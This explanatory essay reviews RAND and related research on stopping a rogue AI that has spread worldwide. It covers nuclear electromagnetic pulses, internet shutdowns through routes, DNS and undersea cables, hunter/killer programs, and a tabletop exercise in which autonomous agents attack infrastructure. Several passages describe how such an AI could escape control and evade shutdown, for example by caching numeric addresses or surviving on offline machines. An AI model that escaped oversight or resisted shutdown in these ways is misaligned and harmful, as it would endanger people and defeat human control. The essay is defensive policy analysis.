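Disconnecting data centres one at a time would not stop an AI system that had already spread to computers in many countries. Some people have suggested shutting down the whole internet in that case, or destroying electronics over large parts of the world. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research institute RAND, said in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering how well they would work.

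Vermeer (2025) assessed some of these options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considers how to stop a *rogue AI*, a system that operates outside human control in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. He assumes that it has spread around the world or soon will, can keep going without human maintenance, and poses an imminent threat to the US government and to people everywhere. Qwen 3.8 27B is not a rogue AI, and people run it at home for their own purposes. But a worldwide cutoff would face the same practical problem with both, because nobody has a list of the machines that hold the copies.

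He considered only measures that might reach the whole world and that the United States could take alone at short notice. He therefore left out cutting power to particular data centres, although he expects such local measures to be critical to any wider plan. He also left out microwave weapons and strikes on power stations, which looked hard to carry out globally.

### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

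A nuclear weapon that explodes at high altitude sends out an *electromagnetic pulse*, a brief burst of energy that creates a voltage in metal. The pulse can burn out electronics and damage the power grid. For a short piece of metal, the voltage is roughly:

**volts = field strength in volts per metre × length in metres**

At the pulse's peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, one centimetre of metal picks up about 500 volts, which can permanently damage small components. Longer wires collect more energy, so equipment connected to long cables is more vulnerable than a laptop running on its battery.

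A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse's field to a tenth, which would leave about 50 volts across a centimetre. Masonry and concrete block less, but still a significant amount. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity that would help against a pulse. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do to real equipment without setting one off. In July 1962 an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out some streetlights in Hawaii, around 1,400 kilometres away, but the test is a poor guide to how a pulse would affect modern computers.

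Strong fields also cover a fairly small area. One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would get less than half the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, would get more than three-quarters of it:

**explosions needed = area to cover ÷ 100,000 square kilometres**

The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, so reaching all of it would take about 80 explosions. Vermeer estimates 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, and covering all of it about 1,500.

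Even with enough weapons, an electromagnetic pulse would help only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people. Vermeer worries that an AI with shielded robots or backups might recover while people were left without the electricity, phones and computers they needed to fight it. Other nuclear-armed countries would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war, and might fire back. He concludes that a pulse may not be viable. If the authorities knew which data centres ran the AI, they could cut the power there and do much less harm.

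A pulse would be even less suitable against a model that people keep on their own computers. The damage depends partly on whether a device is switched on and attached to long cables, so a pulse could black out a country and leave a copy of the model intact on a laptop that was switched off and unplugged. The 2025 blackout in Spain killed people even though it lasted less than a day in mild weather, and a grid with damaged equipment could take far longer to repair.

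### Three ways to shut down the internet

In 2011 Egypt's government cut its population off from the internet by getting a few providers to withdraw their routes. No small group of companies could do this for the whole world. Vermeer considered three possible targets, and targeting any of them would work only if several assumptions held.

| Target | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Routes between networks | The United States gains control of nearly all the largest network companies at once. They can stop traffic quickly. The AI can't set up fast routes through smaller networks. |
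| The system that looks up names | The United States gains control of all 12 organisations that run its central servers. The AI needs names to find other computers. Copies of the records elsewhere don't keep names working. |
| Exchanges and undersea cables | Nearly every country agrees. Thousands of workers disconnect hundreds of sites. Too little traffic finds another way round. |

Vermeer thinks most of the largest network companies, which carry traffic between other networks, are based outside the United States, so they would be hard to control. There is no published list of them. Monitoring systems would probably notice such a large change in routes, and some might reverse it automatically. Vermeer also thinks a very capable AI could easily build new routes through systems it controlled.

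The *domain name system* (DNS), which translates memorable names into the numerical addresses that computers use, seemed to him a more practical option. It depends on 13 root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all American allies.

The internet would keep working at first, because many other servers keep recent records and use them until they expire. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. By then the AI could have saved the numeric addresses it needed, which computers can use directly, so the measure might disconnect almost everyone except the AI.

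Disconnecting the hardware would be harder to get around. There are more than 1,000 internet exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of the world's traffic. But he considers a complete disconnection physically impossible in the time available, because satellites and large companies' private links would still carry some traffic.

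A damaged internet, like a dial-up line during Egypt's shutdown, would delay model files much more than short messages. If each remaining connection carried one megabit a second, copying the 1,200 GB needed for the largest version of Qwen 3.8 would take about 111 days. Slow connections could therefore delay the spread of the largest models for months, but copies already in place could keep exchanging instructions.

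Vermeer expects a shutdown without preparation to cause massive economic harm, but he gives no figure. Factnameh's method for Iran gives a very rough estimate. World output is around $110 trillion a year, or $300 billion a day. If 4% of that depended on the internet, as in the Iranian estimate, a shutdown would cost about $12 billion a day. The real cost would almost certainly be much higher, because Iran's domestic network kept banks running during most of the country's shutdowns and many countries depend on the internet more than Iran does. The estimate also leaves out harm to emergency services, traffic control and other public systems that use the internet.

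### Removing the AI without the internet

In Vermeer's view, the most important limit of a shutdown is that it would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. Copies would remain on machines, and people would have to remove them without using the internet.

Removing every copy of the model while the internet was off would be extremely slow. Investigators would have to find each affected machine and send instructions by phone, radio or post, and many phone calls also travel over internet equipment. Security companies normally deliver updates online. If people had downloaded the model on purpose, the authorities would also need to persuade them to delete it or seize their disks. Anyone who missed or ignored the instructions would still have a copy when the network came back.

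Vox suggested that killing a rogue AI might require shutting down the internet. Vermeer found, more discouragingly, that a government could shut down the internet and still have to deal with the AI.

Vermeer also considers AI programs designed to fight the rogue one. *Digital vermin* would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A *hunter/killer AI* would look for the rogue AI and delete it. He thinks such programs are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. A program strong enough to beat the rogue AI might also escape human control. Its main advantage would be that its makers could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on stolen computing power.

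Either kind of program would have to break into computers, probably without their owners' permission, and digital vermin would slow down a hospital's machines along with everyone else's. Neither could reach an offline laptop. Vermeer suggests using these programs before shutting down the internet, which makes sense because the shutdown would also stop them from spreading.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

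RAND has also asked officials and researchers what they would do in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), which Vermeer co-authored, describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Fifty people took part: seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials.

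The participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of senior officials that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Each session lasted two hours, needed no preparation, and was set 12 to 18 months in the future.

In the first half, the participants learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The participants' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they suspected.

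| Suspected attacker | Response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

A government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so the participants wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Hugging Face had the same problem on a much smaller scale in July 2026, until OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents.

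The participants favoured three measures that made sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have broken into, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In all four runs, they doubted that the United States could carry out a large-scale shutdown of connected machines. They wanted to know which machines they could switch off separately, and noted that the government would need help from manufacturers, including foreign ones.

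The second half was set a week later. The participants now learned that AI agents acting on their own had caused the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals. All four groups wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

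All four groups also considered international cooperation vital, and wanted a private channel to China set up before any such crisis. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the phone and internet networks that the response depended on. The two groups that discussed the public's role could not agree on it. Some people thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

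Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage. This is weak evidence about a real crisis, because the scenario assumed the agents had already spread everywhere. An exercise also can't test whether a measure would work. The exercise does suggest that officials would look for targeted cutoffs before worldwide ones and don't yet have the means to carry them out.

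### Letting a contained AI survive

Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, sets a lower goal for the emergency itself. In his May 2026 framework, an AI's "survival in a contained state is permissible", provided it can't act freely, so an internet shutdown doesn't have to be complete. He accepts that shutting down the whole global network would be particularly difficult, but argues that a partial shutdown could still disrupt the AI, although the AI would probably keep spreading.

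He sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they affect. The examples in the table are for a hostile AI.

| Class | Scale | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting off power and factories |

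In his plan, officials would move up a class only when the damage from the incident was about as great as the damage the stronger measure would cause. This works best for damage that has already happened. If officials have to act on a warning, they also need to allow for the chance that it is wrong and the chance that the shutdown fails. The shutdown is worth ordering only if:

**chance the threat is real × chance the shutdown works × damage threatened > damage from the shutdown**

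For example, if a warning has a 20% chance of being right and a shutdown has a 25% chance of working, the shutdown is justified only if the threatened damage is more than 20 times the damage the shutdown would cause. Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence before any Class 2 measure, but admits that officials may be unlikely to reach that confidence quickly.

He would treat accidents differently. If many AI systems react to one another too fast for people to follow, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash, automatic circuit breakers could separate them and let them restart soon afterwards. Against a hostile AI, each measure would stay in place until people had confirmed that the threat was gone. He acknowledges that he does not explain how officials would tell an accident from a hostile AI at the start.

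In one of his scenarios, which resembles a proliferated model, a swarm of modestly capable agents copy themselves across cloud servers and home devices, and are hard to eradicate because there are so many of them. In another, a capable AI has just escaped and still depends on machines that the authorities can identify, so they have a short time to stop it with narrow measures. The authorities never get that chance with an open-weight model, because anyone can download it from the day of its release.

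Gruetzemacher also disagrees with Vermeer about when to use hunter/killer programs. He thinks they would be most useful for removing an AI after other measures had contained it, because they take too long to contain it themselves. But if those measures included a network shutdown, the programs could not reach most of the infected machines.

Gruetzemacher's main recommendation is to make shutdowns less harmful ahead of time, for example by preparing backup power and supplies of food and medicine. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown when they needed one, and a hostile AI would have more reason to expect it. A government with less to lose from a shutdown might also order one on weaker evidence. The framework doesn't cover international cooperation, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no country could deal with an AI spread across borders without getting other countries' help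 or violating their sovereignty.

### Data centres and personal computers

Barnett and colleagues had reached a similar view of the extreme measures in July 2025. They consider an AI confined to data centres easier to stop than one that has spread across personal computers. For the latter, they mention cutting off parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and widespread cyberattacks, but only as ideas for further research. Vermeer published this kind of research on electromagnetic pulses four months later, with discouraging results.

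The authorities would also have to find the machines, for example by tracing their internet addresses. Barnett and colleagues warn that this might be "effectively impossible" if the AI ran on many home computers or on a network of hacked ones.

One of Barnett and colleagues' plans, "Last-minute Wake-up", assumes that governments do little until AI has caused substantial harm. Governments would then shut down the dangerous systems and start monitoring the computers that can run or train advanced AI. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave consumer computers out of this, but think that may be impossible if advanced models have already spread. They put the technology for monitoring or restricting consumer computers in their lowest category, for measures that don't yet have a working prototype. They see no technical obstacle to restricting the release of open-weight models with dangerous abilities.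 This would work only for models that developers haven't yet published.

### Planning before a crisis

Vermeer's conclusions are pessimistic partly because he considered only measures that one country could take alone at short notice. He says that governments and companies that had agreed on plans beforehand could respond quickly at a local, regional or national level and cause less collateral damage. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, similarly proposes kill switches that people agree on in advance and test regularly.

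Vermeer is more hopeful about protecting infrastructure from a hostile AI than about shutting the AI down. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even an AI far more intelligent than people would have to obey the laws of physics and the limits of computation, so engineers could design defences that don't depend on outsmarting it. Gruetzemacher's examples include robots that stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly authorises them, and power stations with a physical shutdown control that hackers can't bypass.

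*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post replying to their work, points out that even open-weight models would no longer threaten human survival if such defences could reliably stop a superintelligent AI when it tried to cause harm. Nobody would then need to find every copy. Gruetzemacher would begin with the easiest protections, but says it is unclear which organisations could manage the work as a whole.
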